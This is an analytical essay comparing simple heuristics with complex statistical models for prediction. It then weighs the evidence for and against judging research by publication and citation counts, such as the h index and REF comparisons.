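The best-known field test compared ways of dividing money among investments. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for showing how to choose the best mix of assets from their expected returns and how they move together. In 2009 Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal tested 14 versions of this approach against dividing the money equally. On seven investment problems, they used each model with ten years of data to set the mix for the next month, then moved forward a month and repeated the process.

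*Homo Heuristicus* reports that equal division ranked first of the 15 methods on returns adjusted for the investor's dislike of risk, second on the amount of trading required, and fifth on the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return per unit of risk. None of the 14 models compared with it was consistently better. With 25 assets, a model must estimate 25 average returns, 25 variances and 300 covariances from 120 months of data, so its estimates vary greatly from sample to sample. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that the standard approach would need about 3,000 months to outperform equal division with 25 assets.

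In 2010 Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington blamed the poor results of optimised portfolios in DeMiguel's study on its short data window. They argued that ten years of returns can lead to absurd expectations, such as shares earning less than cash. When they used longer records or plausible guesses about returns, the optimised portfolios usually did better than equal division. Both results fit the theory of bias and variance, because a sensible guess about returns reduces variance, as equal division does.

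Experienced retail managers often predict that a customer who has bought nothing for about nine months will not buy again. *The bias bias* (Brighton and Gigerenzer, 2015) describes a study that compared such rules with a statistical model of purchases and drop-outs, using 40 weeks of data to predict the next 40. The managers' rules were right for 83 per cent of clothing customers and 77 per cent of both airline and music customers, compared with 75, 74 and 77 per cent for the model. The rules were also easier to use, but their cut-offs came from managers who had watched customers for years, so they drew on more experience than the 40 weeks of data.

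Google Flu Trends used web searches to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. Google's engineers had compared 50 million search terms with past records and kept the 45 that matched best, a procedure very likely to pick up accidental patterns. The system underestimated the swine flu wave of 2009, and after Google revised it, its estimates were too high for most of 2011 to 2013. In 2022 Konstantinos Katsikopoulos, Şimşek, Buckmann and Gigerenzer found that a rule that repeats the most recent official figure had a smaller average error than Google Flu Trends between 2007 and 2015.

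The rule worked because flu changes gradually and the latest figure already reflects recent changes. But the rule was compared with a model that ignored the official figures when making its forecasts. David Lazer and colleagues had shown in 2014 that combining the search data with the delayed official figures worked better than using either alone, so the searches did contain useful information, which Google had used badly.

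Sports forecasts are another popular but weaker example. Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2009), in *Fast and frugal forecasting*, report that ranking the players at Wimbledon in 2003 by how many amateur players had heard of them predicted 72 per cent of the matches. The tournament's expert seeding predicted 69 per cent, a difference of about four matches out of 127. When other researchers repeated the study in 2005, the amateurs' name recognition predicted 68 per cent of the matches and the seeding 70 per cent. Name recognition also did worse than the experts at the 2004 European football championship.

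### Predicting how children's lives turn out

In the largest recent comparison, *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset...*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used a long-running survey of children born in large American cities between 1998 and 2000. From more than 15,000 features recorded between birth and age nine, they predicted 484 outcomes at age 15, including school suspensions, health and household income. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome on data from about 2,100 families. They used different families to choose the best model and to measure its accuracy, so that a model that did well by chance would not look better than it was.

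The measure of accuracy was R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for predicting the average for everybody. The median R² across the 484 outcomes was 0.03. For 31 per cent of outcomes, the selected model did no better than predicting the average.

The benchmark was a regression on the one feature with the strongest linear relationship to the outcome in the training data. The complex procedure's median gain in R² over this benchmark was 0.01. Among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the gain was 0.06. The one-feature regression did better for 31 per cent of outcomes. It was a candidate each time, but choosing among thousands of models can itself cause overfitting, and the procedure picked another model that happened to do better on the families used for selection.

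For height at 15, a regression on two features, the child's sex and height percentile at nine, matched the selected model's R² of 0.62. Height had seemed to be one of the few outcomes for which complexity helped, because the best single feature, sex, gave an R² of 0.33. Someone who knew a little about growth could have written down the two-feature model without machine learning.

These figures support simple models more than they support heuristics. Finding the benchmark's one feature required a search through 15,000, which nobody could do in their head. No method can gain much when almost nothing is predictable, and having 15,000 features on 2,100 families is close to the worst case for a flexible model. Cantrell and colleagues expect that flexible models may gain more from government registers, which cover many more people but often lack the best cues. In one study they cite, a small survey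 predicted births better than a large register, largely because it recorded whether people intended to have children.

### Where complex models do better

With enough cases, a flexible model can learn real patterns that a simple rule cannot represent. In 2003 Claudia Perlich, Foster Provost and Jeffrey Simonoff compared logistic regression with decision trees on 36 data sets, increasing the number of training cases step by step. Regression tended to be better with few cases and trees with many, and the better method often changed as more cases were added from the same data set. A researcher who tested only one sample size could therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion about the others.

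Complex models have also improved against simple ones in forecasting competitions. In 1979 Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon tested 22 methods on 111 business and economic series, and a very simple one that relied mostly on the latest observation beat more complex ones. In Makridakis's 2018 competition, with 100,000 series, the winner combined a classical formula with a neural network, but all six entries that used machine learning alone did worse than a simple average of three standard methods. In the 2020 competition, on more than 40,000 series of Walmart sales, the best entries used machine-learning models that learned from thousands of related products at once, so each forecast drew on far more than one product's history. The winner was over 20 per cent more accurate than the best statistical benchmark, but fewer than one team in ten beat that benchmark.

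Complex models have succeeded most clearly in areas where the underlying rules do not change. The same physics governs how every protein folds, and AlphaFold, trained on large databases of known structures, predicts protein shapes far better than any short list of cues could. The rules of chess and Go are also fixed, and a program can generate as many practice games as it needs.

Simple heuristics did best on small tables of data, but complex models have improved there too. In *Nature* in 2025, Noah Hollmann, Frank Hutter and colleagues described TabPFN, a neural network for tables of up to 10,000 rows. They generated millions of artificial tables, each with a different hidden relationship between its columns, and trained the network to fill in missing entries. Given a real table, the network processes the past cases and the new case together and predicts the missing entry without further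 training. On classification tasks, it took 2.8 seconds to outperform a combination of the strongest earlier methods that had been tuned for four hours.

Pretraining weakens the link between flexibility and variance. The network can represent complicated patterns, but it has already learned from the artificial tables which patterns are plausible, so a small sample is less likely to mislead it. Like a heuristic, it starts with assumptions about the data. If simple rules are favoured because they reduce variance, a pretrained model may do the same with less bias.

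Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN against other machine learning methods but not against take-the-best or tallying, and there seems to be no published direct test of the two approaches. Cantrell and colleagues did not use TabPFN, and call its performance on their outcomes an open question. A fair test would give both sides the same information. A person who uses tallying knows that a pilot study should count in a project's favour, while TabPFN receives a column of ones and zeros and has to infer from the data whether a one counts for or against the project. That knowledge could decide the result with ten past cases but would hardly matter with 1,000.

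### When the setting changes

More data help only if the new cases resemble the old. Suppose a flexible model learns from past grants that large projects in chemistry do 10 points better than a simple weighted sum predicts. In the next round, they do only 4 points better. The weighted sum is then wrong by 4 points and the flexible model by 6. If they had done 6 points better, the weighted sum would be wrong by 6 points and the flexible model by 4, so the flexible model would be better.

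*Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. A linear model, which is a weighted sum, predicts better than a flexible model in a new setting if less than half of the extra pattern the flexible model learned carries over. The proof assumes that the linear part of the relationship and the distribution of the cues are the same in both settings. If a cue's own weight changes, for instance because applicants learn to add token pilot studies, the linear model will be wrong as well. Tallying has no fitted weights to go out of date, but it will also fail if a cue stops being informative.

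Testing for this problem requires data from a later period or another place, because holding back a random part of the same data does not reveal it. *Epistemic Compression* (Lukas, 2026) ran such a test on records of intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2019. The measure was the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. A neural network scored 95 per cent on its training data and 76 per cent on later patients. A logistic regression on features chosen by experts stayed between 72 and 74 per cent throughout.

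The neural network was slightly more accurate than the regression on the later patients, even in its worst period, when it scored 74 per cent. Lukas nevertheless counts the result as a win for the regression, because its accuracy changed less. A hospital that wants the best predictions would choose the network, though it would be badly wrong to expect 95 per cent accuracy. The regression's advantage is that its past performance was a reliable guide to its future performance.

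Lukas also reviewed 15 published areas of application and scored each for stability, amount of data and similar features. Complex models did better in all five stable areas, such as physics and games, while simple models did better in eight of the ten shifting areas, such as medicine and finance. Lukas selected the areas and calls the review exploratory. If simple models were judged better partly because their accuracy declined less, as in the intensive-care data, the eight-out-of-ten figure overstates how often they were more accurate.

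### Conditions that favour each side

| Condition | Favours simple rules | Favours complex models |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | Fewer than about ten past cases per cue | Hundreds of cases per cue, or pretraining on similar problems |
| Noise | Cues explain less than half of the variation | Cues explain most of the variation |
| Stability | Relationships change between the past cases and the new ones | Relationships stay the same |
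| Number of cues | Many cues for the number of cases | Few cues, or enough cases to learn how many cues interact |
| Redundancy | Cues overlap, so their exact weights matter little | Each cue adds something different |
| Spread of weights | Nearly equal (tallying), or one cue far ahead (take-the-best) | Clearly unequal, with several cues that matter |

These thresholds are rough, and the conditions interact. A complex model needs more cases when the data are noisy, but instability limits how many it can use, because old cases become less relevant. A funder that changes its priorities every three years cannot solve the problem by waiting for 20 years of records.

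Whether redundant cues favour tallying depends on the method it is compared with. Einhorn and Hogarth found that correlated cues help equal weights against regression, because errors in the weights then do less damage. Goldstein and Gigerenzer list low redundancy as a condition that favours tallying, but their comparison is with take-the-best. When cues do not overlap, each extra cue that tallying counts adds information that take-the-best has ignored.

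A funder with 20 old grants and five cues has fewer cases than regression needs in every version of the worked example except the one with very unequal weights. Even in that version, if the funder knows which cue has the weight of 0.9 and uses only that one, its avoidable error is about 0.18, half that of regression.

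## The case for judging research by simple publication and citation rules

Publication and citation counts are among the easiest cues for a funder to obtain, because databases already hold them for most researchers. A bibliometric rule is a heuristic that judges research by these counts. In *Heuristics as conceptual lens for understanding and studying the usage of bibliometrics*, Bornmann and Marewski (2019) call such rules bibliometrics-based heuristics and propose studying them as Gigerenzer's group studies take-the-best and tallying.

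Lutz Bornmann is a bibliometrician, who measures research by its publications and citations, and Julian Marewski is a decision scientist who is rather critical of the practice. They apply the idea of ecological rationality to research evaluation. They think hardly any indicator is good or bad in itself, so researchers should find out in which settings each one leads to good judgements, and whether peer review or another indicator does better there. A count of papers might be a fair way to compare young psychologists but a poor way to compare historians with neuroscientists, who publish far more papers. They complain that bibliometricians mostly argue about which indicators are flawed and should be abandoned. As in *Opium in science and society*, they do not recommend that evaluators rely on counts.

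Whether a citation count is a useful cue depends on why researchers cite. The sociologist Robert Merton held that they cite the work that influenced them, in order to give credit. If so, each citation is some evidence that a person who knows the subject valued the work. Others think that authors cite well-known names to persuade their readers, in which case a count partly measures reputation. Bornmann and Marewski suggest that researchers may do either, depending on the situation. Some may also cite whichever paper on a topic already has the most citations. If many do, a paper's 200 citations are not 200 independent judgements of its value.

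### Rules with search, stopping and decision steps

Bornmann and Marewski wrote their rules in the same form as the heuristics in the toolbox. The first two rules below are theirs, and the third is from Bornmann and Hug's *Bibliometrics-based heuristics* (2020).

| Task | Search | Stop | Decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlist applicants for a fellowship | Find the articles and reviews that each applicant published during the PhD | When the list is complete | Shortlist the applicants with the most papers |
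| Rate an institute | Find the articles and reviews it published over several years | When the list is complete | Rate it above average if more than a set share, such as 20 per cent, are among the 10 per cent most cited in their field and year |
| Choose between two similar applicants | Compare them on one indicator at a time | At the first indicator on which they differ substantially | Choose the applicant with the better score |

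The evidence for the first rule, which ranks applicants by number of papers, comes mainly from a 2016 study by Hugo Horta and João Santos. They found that people who published during their PhD went on to publish more and collect more citations than people who did not. This supports asking whether an applicant has published, but it does not show that someone with six papers will do better than someone with three. The study's outcomes were also later papers and citations, so a funder who wants findings that replicate would need different evidence. Bornmann and Marewski limit the rule to applicants from the same field, since a historian would almost always rank below a neuroscientist.

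An average institute has 10 per cent of its papers among the 10 per cent most cited, by definition, so the second rule requires more than twice the average. How well it works depends on the number of papers. An exactly average institute with 20 papers needs at least five highly cited ones to pass, and has a 4.3 per cent chance of doing so by luck. Among 200 average institutes of that size, about nine would pass. With 50 papers the chance falls to 0.9 per cent, but the rule then misses many good institutes. An institute whose papers each have a 15 per cent chance of being highly cited, one and a half times the average, would pass only 12 per cent of the time.

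Bornmann and Hug suggest the third rule as an alternative to drawing lots, which some funders have tried for applicants the panel cannot separate. They recommend ordering the indicators by the funder's goals. A funder that cares most about excellence, then collaboration, then work across disciplines would look first at highly cited papers, then at the number of co-authors, then at the number of subject categories in which the applicant has published. The rule follows the same steps as take-the-best, but take-the-best orders its cues by how often they lead to the right choice. An order based on goals reflects what the funder wants, so past cases cannot prove it wrong. The funder also has to decide how large a difference counts as substantial. In the mathematical version of the rule any difference is enough, so an applicant with six highly cited papers ranks above one with five, although that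 gap could easily be due to chance.

Bornmann and Hug think counts alone may be enough for comparing the research output of countries. For individual researchers, they prefer to combine counts with peer review, for example by using a rule to draw up a shortlist and leaving the final choice to a panel. A funder that shortlisted 60 of 200 applications this way would cut the panel's reading by 70 per cent, but the panel would miss any good projects among the other 140.

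### Making counts comparable across fields

Biologists usually publish more papers than economists, and their papers collect more citations. *Field normalization of scientometric indicators* (2018) explains that a raw count may therefore rank a biologist and an economist wrongly, because the economist may be more productive once the evaluator adjusts for differences between their fields.

Field normalisation is the usual correction. The simplest method divides a paper's citations by the average for papers from the same field and year. A history paper with 12 citations scores 3 if the average is 4, while a neuroscience paper with 30 citations scores 1 if the average is 30. The institute rule instead ranks all papers from a field and year by citations and checks whether the paper is in the top 10 per cent. The Leiden Manifesto, a set of principles that bibliometricians published in 2015, recommends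 this percentile method as the most robust. A single paper with 5,000 citations can greatly raise an institute's average, but it counts only once as a top paper.

Both methods depend on where the evaluator draws the boundaries of a field. A good paper in a small, rarely cited specialty will look mediocre if the database puts it in a large category with popular topics. *Should citations be field-normalized in evaluative bibliometrics?* (2019) tested whether normalising improves judgements, and the results were inconclusive. The paper describes a simpler alternative, showing each researcher's plain counts next to those of several comparable people in the same field. Experts can interpret these counts easily, but the approach hardly works for someone who publishes in several fields.

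In 2020 Bornmann turned this kind of advice into decision trees. The first helps an evaluator decide whether a simple indicator, such as the average number of citations per paper, is good enough or whether the comparison needs a field-normalised one. The second is for readers of the Leiden Ranking, which compares universities by their share of top papers, and helps them decide whether a small gap between two universities is substantial. Bornmann advises against building such a tree for the social sciences and humanities, because the database behind the ranking does not cover them well enough.

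### The h index and when a department can use it

The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the h index, the best-known bibliometric indicator, in 2005. A researcher has an index of h if h of their papers have at least h citations each and the rest have no more than h. A researcher whose five papers have 40, 30, 12, 8 and 6 citations has an h index of 5, while one with a single paper cited 5,000 times and four never cited has an h index of 1. According to *The h-index* (2021), a handbook chapter, the index spread partly because it is easy to calculate.

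In *h-index Research in Scientometrics*, Bornmann (2014) warned that the h-index is not fit for comparing researchers who differ in field, publication years or career stage, because it does not correct for these differences. He added that most people who use it are not bibliometricians. In an earlier study of biomedical researchers, he and two colleagues found that the index mainly reflects how many papers someone has written.

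A university department is a more promising setting, because its members may work in similar ways. Bornmann, Christian Ganser and Alexander Tekles asked in 2022 whether a department could use the h index to compare its own researchers. Their answer depends on how similar the researchers' publication and citation habits are, which a department can explore with simulation software for the statistics programs Stata and R. The user specifies the number of researchers, how often they publish and how many citations their papers attract. The program then simulates several years of publications and citations and calculates the researchers' h indices. The manual by Tekles (2020) describes options for dividing the researchers into subgroups and plotting the gap between them.

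A chemistry department could simulate the h indices of two groups that are equally good by the standards of their own specialties, where one specialty attracts more citations. If the simulated indices stay close, differences between real colleagues probably reflect more than their choice of specialty, but if they differ widely, the department should not use the index. The h index grows roughly with the square root of a person's total citations, so the gap in h is smaller than the gap in citations. Working in a specialty with 20 per cent more citations raises the index by about 10 per cent, which matters little if colleagues differ by a factor of two, but working in one with four times as many citations doubles it.

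Simulation can also expose a bad rule before anyone adopts it. In 2019, Hirsch proposed the hα index, a variant of the h index that counts only those papers in a researcher's h index on which no co-author has a higher h index. Bornmann, Ganser and colleagues (2019) simulated its use in *Does the hα index reinforce the Matthew effect in science?* and found that it strengthens the Matthew effect, in which famous researchers get more recognition than unknown ones for similar work. Such a simulation depends on its assumptions about how researchers publish and cite. It can show that a rule would favour some researchers over others who are equally good, but not whether high scores correlate with good research.

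### How closely counts match peer review

The main evidence that simple counts can be good enough comes from comparing them with time-consuming panel reviews. Between 2006 and 2008, the German science council rated sociology research by having 16 well-known sociologists assess more than 200 research units and read selected publications from each institution. Each reviewer had to make as many as 80 separate judgements, and the group met on 15 days. Each reviewer spent two to three months on the work, for a total of about three to four years of professors' time.

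Katrin Auspurg, Andreas Diekmann and colleagues later used regression to see how well publication and citation numbers explained the ratings of research quality. They concluded in 2015, as Bornmann and Marewski recount, that such numbers could have measured quality much as the panel did. The reviewers had tried not to judge by metrics alone, but they received basic publication statistics for each institution, so some of the agreement may come from the panel using the same numbers.

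In 2012, Diekmann and two colleagues compared articles that had won the Thyssen foundation's social science prizes with a control group of articles that had won nothing. The first-prize articles had the most citations on average, followed by the second-prize articles, the third-prize articles and the control group. They counted only citations from before the award, so the prize could not have caused them. Bornmann and Marewski infer that the jury might as well have picked its winners by citations.

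Citation counts could not replace a jury that knew what it was looking for, because an average difference between groups does not identify the individual winners. Suppose that one of ten articles deserves the prize, and that prize-worthy articles typically score one standard deviation above the others on citations, which is a large difference. A jury that always chose the most cited article would then find the right one only about 34 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by drawing lots.

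The largest comparisons use the Research Excellence Framework (REF), which the UK uses to judge its universities and distribute research money. In 2014 expert panels in 36 fields rated papers and other outputs on a scale of up to four stars. In 2018 David Pride and Petr Knoth analysed about 190,000 of these papers from 154 institutions and found strong correlations between citations and the panels' ratings of institutions, up to 0.80 in a field with 37 institutions. With so few institutions, that figure is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.65 to 0.89. It is also the highest of the 36 fields, so chance probably inflated it.

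Agreement is much weaker for single papers. The Metric Tide, a 2015 review of the use of metrics in British research assessment, found low agreement between citations and the panels' scores for individual papers. Mike Thelwall and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2023 with 87,739 articles submitted to the next REF. The correlation between field-normalised citations and reviewers' scores was positive in all 34 fields and ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. No field had a citation count above which every article was excellent, so the top 10 per cent will always include some papers that reviewers consider less than excellent.

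Both results can be true at once because averaging removes a lot of chance variation. Suppose that citations and reviewers' scores correlate at 0.3 for single papers, that a tenth of the variation in each lies between departments, and that the two would correlate at 0.9 for departments with an unlimited number of papers. The agreement between department averages then depends on how many papers go into them:

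| Papers per department | Correlation between citations and reviewers' scores |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.80 |
| 200 | 0.87 |

In every row of the table, the citation count is an equally weak cue to the quality of any one paper. A government dividing money between universities could reasonably use the averages, but a hiring committee looking at a candidate's five best papers is close to the top of the table, where there are few papers to average.

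Vincent Traag and Ludo Waltman pointed out in 2019 that an institution's size can also inflate the agreement between citations and peer review. A university with 4,000 papers will have more four-star papers and more highly cited papers than one with 400, even if reviewers' scores and citations are unrelated. In 2017 Anne-Wil Harzing, who develops software for citation analysis, ranked British universities by total citations and reported a correlation of 0.97 with a REF-based ranking that also depends on size. Traag and Waltman therefore also compared the share of papers that panels rated highly with the share that were highly cited. On this measure, citation results were close to those of peer review in physics, clinical medicine and public health, and Traag and Waltman concluded that metrics might be an alternative to peer review in those fields.

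Size also affects the departmental h index, which pools the papers of a whole department. *A scientists' view of scientometrics* (2017) reports that this index followed the results of the UK's 2008 assessment more closely than a field-normalised citation score did, although one very strong researcher can dominate it. But when *Big fish and small ponds* (2022) randomly shuffled citation counts among institutions, keeping each institution's number of papers the same, the departmental h indices hardly changed, so the index mostly measures the number of papers. *Comparison of the Hirsch-index with standard bibliometric indicators and with peer judgment*, a study of 147 chemistry groups in the Netherlands, found that the h index and a field-normalised score agreed about equally well with expert ratings, but that the normalised score was more suitable for small groups in rarely cited specialties.

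All of these comparisons are retrospective. *Predicting results of the Research Excellence Framework using departmental h-Index* (2014) is a rare test on new cases, with forecasts for biology, chemistry, physics and sociology set out before the REF results were released. In 2015 the same researchers reported that their forecasts had failed to predict with any accuracy the overall results, or which universities would rise or fall compared with 2008. An indicator can match an existing ranking well because the same universities tend to stay near the top, yet be no help in detecting change, which is much of the reason for repeating an assessment.

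### Why the evidence shows that less is equal

Bornmann and Marewski describe these findings as a possible "less-is-equal" effect, in which a simple tool and an elaborate procedure lead to similar judgements. They ask whether a bibliometric rule could ever do better than peer review, which would be a "less-is-more" effect like those Gigerenzer's group reports. Studies that score a rule by its agreement with a panel cannot detect such an effect, because they treat the panel's judgements as correct and the rule can at best match them.

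Panel scores are also an imperfect measure of quality, since reviewers often disagree about the same work. Suppose that two independent panels' scores for single papers correlate at 0.4. If each panel's errors are pure chance, its scores correlate with the papers' real quality at √0.4, or about 0.63. A citation count that correlates with the panel at 0.5, as in Thelwall's strongest fields, would then correlate with real quality at 0.5/0.63, or about 0.79, making it a better measure of quality than the panel. Citation counts that correlate with the panel at 0.3 or 0.1 would be worse than the panel, correlating with real quality at about 0.47 and 0.16.

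This calculation makes citations look more accurate than they are if they share errors with the panel, because the two then agree even when both are wrong. Citations and panels may both favour famous universities and fashionable topics. In the three fields where Traag and Waltman found the closest agreement, the REF also allowed the panels to consult citation data.

If citation counts judge research as well as peer review does, the cheaper method should be used. An official review put the cost of the UK's 2014 Research Excellence Framework at about £246 million. Universities spent most of that on preparing their submissions, and only a small part paid for panel members to read them. Replacing the readers with citation counts would save a lot only if universities also wrote much less for the exercise. They might instead put that effort into raising their counts, which would make the counts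 less informative.

Showing that a rule beats the panel requires a third outcome to compare both against, such as whether findings replicate or how researchers' careers turn out. Harzing (2024) used careers in *The individual annualised h-index*. Her index, the hIa, divides each paper's citations by its number of authors, calculates an h index from the results, and divides that by the number of years since the researcher's first proper publication. If the papers of the researcher with 40, 30, 12, 8 and 6 citations have 4, 2, 1, 4 and 3 authors, the adjusted counts are 10, 15, 12, 2 and 2, which give an h index of 3. After ten years of publishing, the hIa is 0.3.

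Harzing followed 146 professors and associate professors at the University of Melbourne from 2013 to 2023. Just over two thirds of the associate professors became full professors. In 2013, those who were later promoted already had an hIa nearly 40 per cent higher than those who were not, while their citations and ordinary h indices were only 5 to 7 per cent higher. The 20 people who later left for another institution also had higher scores than those who stayed, by 50 per cent for hIa, 11 per cent for citations and 2 per cent for the h index.

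These are real forecasts, since Harzing had the scores ten years before she counted the promotions. But she was testing her own index at a single university. The two groups of associate professors had almost the same h index in 2013, so the gap in hIa must come from the corrections for co-authors and years. Someone who reaches the same h index in fewer years gets a higher hIa, and people who rose quickly to associate professor may be more likely to rise again. A simpler rule, the number of years since the first publication, might have predicted promotion about as well. Also, another committee decides promotions, and it sees the candidate's publication record.

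In claiming that the hIa index is fair to all disciplines, Harzing assumes that Melbourne's professors are equally good in every field. If so, a fair index should give each field the same average. The humanities had barely a fifth as many citations as the life sciences. The hIa averages were much closer to equal, but the average in the humanities was still 21 to 37 per cent lower than in the other four groups of disciplines.

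The index also did worst at predicting who would receive the university's highest research title. The 13 professors with that title stood out most clearly on total citations, which keep growing throughout a career, and they had been publishing for an average of 37 years. Harzing concluded that the hIa suits promotion decisions and that plain citation counts suit lifetime awards, which is the kind of answer Bornmann and Marewski were asking for.

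## The case against judging research by publication and citation counts

Bornmann and Marewski want researchers to test bibliometric rules, but think most evaluators who already use counts use them badly. In an essay posted in 2018 and published in a journal in 2024, Marewski and Bornmann compare numbers to opium, because numbers give people something to hold on to while clouding their judgement. They trace this reliance on numbers to the old ideals that a procedure should give the same answer whoever carries it out and that one procedure should suit every problem.

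Critics mainly compare the use of these counts to significance testing. Many social scientists check whether p is below 0.05 without asking whether the test suits their question, and by one estimate the average article in the *Academy of Management Journal* in 2012 contained 99 p-values. Evaluators treat the h index in much the same way. Anyone can look it up and compare two researchers' scores, and a committee can point to it when a rejected candidate complains.

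The index also contains an arbitrary choice that few users notice. Hirsch could as easily have required each of the h papers to have at least 2h citations instead of h. A researcher with five papers cited five times each has an h index of 5, while one with four papers cited 100 times each has an h index of 4. Under the alternative rule, their scores would be 2 and 4, reversing their order.

Counts can also miss important work for a long time. In 1961 William Shockley and Hans Queisser published the theoretical limit on the efficiency of a simple solar cell, and other scientists hardly cited it for 40 years. Several of the papers that persuaded geologists that continents move also have few citations. The physicist Peter Higgs, who won a Nobel prize in 2013, said he had published too little to get an academic job today.

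Marewski and Bornmann doubt that any single rule could be best, because the choice of rule depends on how harmful misses and false alarms are. Nobody can say how valuable a missed discovery about cancer would have been. But expert panels also make both kinds of error and know no more about how harmful those errors are, so this argument does not favour panels over counts.

They recommend that evaluators know the research field, bibliometrics and statistics, and use citation counts only alongside expert reading of the papers. They also suggest that evaluators rely only on numbers they could calculate from scratch. This would prevent many mistakes, but few committees have members with all three kinds of knowledge, and counts are attractive mainly because they save experts' time.

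### Declarations against the misuse of numbers

Reformers have mostly attacked the journal impact factor. To calculate it for a given year, the company Clarivate divides that year's citations to the journal's papers from the previous two years by the number of citable papers from those two years. Spires-Jones and Belin (2022), two journal editors, explain in *Impact fact(or) fiction?* that the measure dates from a time when librarians needed help choosing which journals to buy.

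The impact factor was a reasonable guide for librarians, who buy whole journals, but it is a poor guide to a single paper. Suppose a journal published 100 papers, and ten received 82 citations each while the other 90 received two each. Its impact factor is 10, five times the citation count of a typical paper in the journal.

In December 2012, a group of editors and publishers of scholarly journals met in San Francisco and drafted the Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA). It asks evaluators not to use journal-based measures to judge the quality of individual articles or to make decisions about hiring, promotion and funding. It accepts measures of individual articles, including citation data, as part of a wider assessment.

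The Leiden Manifesto's ten principles include using numbers to support expert judgement, letting researchers check the data about themselves, and avoiding false precision, such as quoting impact factors to three decimal places. The manifesto also warns that relying on a single indicator invites gaming, and recommends using several and reviewing them regularly.

The largest current reform is the Agreement on Reforming Research Assessment of 2022. Its signatories form the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA). They promise to base assessment mainly on qualitative judgement, with peer review at its centre, and to use numbers responsibly. They should also share an action plan within a year of signing. More than 800 organisations had signed by the end of 2025. However, Leiden Madtrics' *Launch of a new tool to track CoARA signatories* warns that a signature does not show how seriously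 an organisation takes the agreement, and that action plans vary in ambition.

According to Cambridge University Press' *Supporting reform on research assessment* (2026), the US National Institutes of Health asked for advice in June 2026 on how to reward collaboration, transparency and replication, and said that current measures of success rely heavily on publication and citation counts.

One university can do little by ignoring journal prestige on its own, because its young researchers still need prestigious papers to find their next job if other employers consider prestige. Shawrav (2026), in *From interdependent movements to shared action*, argues that separate reforms of publishing and assessment can send researchers inconsistent signals, and proposes coordinating them.

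### Whether prestigious journals publish sounder work

Journal prestige could still be a useful cue if prestigious journals published more reliable findings. This seems plausible, since they accept fewer than one in ten submissions.

A journal's prestige and its impact factor are related but not the same. In *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences* (2026), researchers compared pairs of journals and other outlets, and preferred the one with the higher impact factor 64 per cent of the time, from 54 per cent in history to 71 per cent in biology. Rankings built from each field's preferences matched 71 per cent of the same choices, so even a field's own consensus predicted individual preferences only moderately well. In *A&A community survey on the future of scientific publishing* (2026), astronomers put a journal's reputation first when choosing where to publish, well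 ahead of impact metrics.

Most studies of reliability use the impact factor because it is easy to obtain. Brembs (2018) reviewed them in *Prestigious Science Journals Struggle to Reach Even Average Reliability*. He set retractions aside, because they affect only about 0.05 per cent of papers and readers may check famous journals more closely. These are the main results for the other papers:

| Field | Measure of soundness | Result in higher-ranked journals |
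|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | Duplicated images | Fewer |
| Crystallography | Quality of molecular models | Below average in five famous journals |
| Psychiatric genetics | Sample size and accuracy of effects | Smaller samples, more exaggerated effects |
| Neuroscience | Statistical power | No difference |
| Cognitive neuroscience and psychology | Statistical power | Lower |
| Animal experiments | Reporting of randomisation and blinding | Randomisation reported less often, no difference in blinding |
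| Medicine | Criteria for good evidence | More criteria met in two studies, no difference in two others |

Brembs concluded that, on the most cautious reading of the evidence, a paper's reliability does not depend on the journal it appears in. The table supports this better than his stronger suggestion that prestigious journals are often worse. He also wrote that no study had found the soundest experiments in higher-ranked journals, which seems to conflict with the two medical studies. Brembs selected the evidence for the review alone, and he later published a correction for several errors, including writing "rejection rates" where he meant acceptance rates.

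Dougherty and Horne (2022) tested the idea on a much larger scale in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, using data from a program that recalculates p-values from the statistics printed in a paper. Of 45,144 articles in psychology and neuroscience, 12.6 per cent contained at least one error that changed whether a result was significant. Most errors favoured the authors. Of the results that were really not significant, 4.8 per cent appeared as significant, while only 0.3 per cent of significant results appeared as not significant.

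Articles with such an error averaged 52 citations, compared with 47 for those without. The difference is tiny, about a twentieth of a standard deviation, and articles that report more tests have more chances to contain an error. Once Dougherty and Horne allowed for the number of tests, citations did not predict the error rate.

Journals with higher impact factors had fewer errors, from about four per 100 tests in the lowest-ranked journals to just under two in the highest-ranked. Most of the improvement was among journals with impact factors below 2. This contradicts a study of 18 journals in Brembs's review, which found more errors in higher-ranked journals.

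Evidence was slightly weaker in higher-ranked journals. Dougherty and Horne estimated how probable a real effect was for about 299,000 significant results, assuming even odds beforehand. The probability fell from about 0.90 at the lowest impact factors to 0.87 at the highest. In 190 replications, of which 80 succeeded, findings from higher-ranked journals also replicated less often, but the data could barely distinguish this from no relationship. Citation counts again made no difference. The study used 2017 impact factors for articles dating back to 1985, and the program could not tell a paper's main tests from minor ones. Even so, a cue that changes the probability by three percentage points is of little use for judging a paper.

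*Excess Success for Psychology Articles in the Journal Science* tested whether articles reported more successful experiments than would be expected. If four experiments each have an even chance of success, all four will succeed only 6 per cent of the time, so an article that reports four successes out of four has probably left something out. By this kind of calculation, 15 of 18 psychology articles in *Science* appeared to report too many successes. The analysis did not compare them with articles in less famous journals, which may be just as bad.

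The strength of the results a journal publishes can also change. *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?* examined 240,355 psychology articles from 2004 to 2024 and treated p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 as a sign of weak results, because findings in that range replicate less often. *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began*, by the same researcher and published by the Association for Psychological Science, reports that top journals used to publish weaker results than other journals but now publish stronger ones. An evaluator who learned from the older studies to distrust top psychology journals would now be wrong. But researchers at the highest-ranked universities still publish the weakest p-values, and about two thirds of that pattern seems to come from their preference for laborious, expensive and subtle topics.

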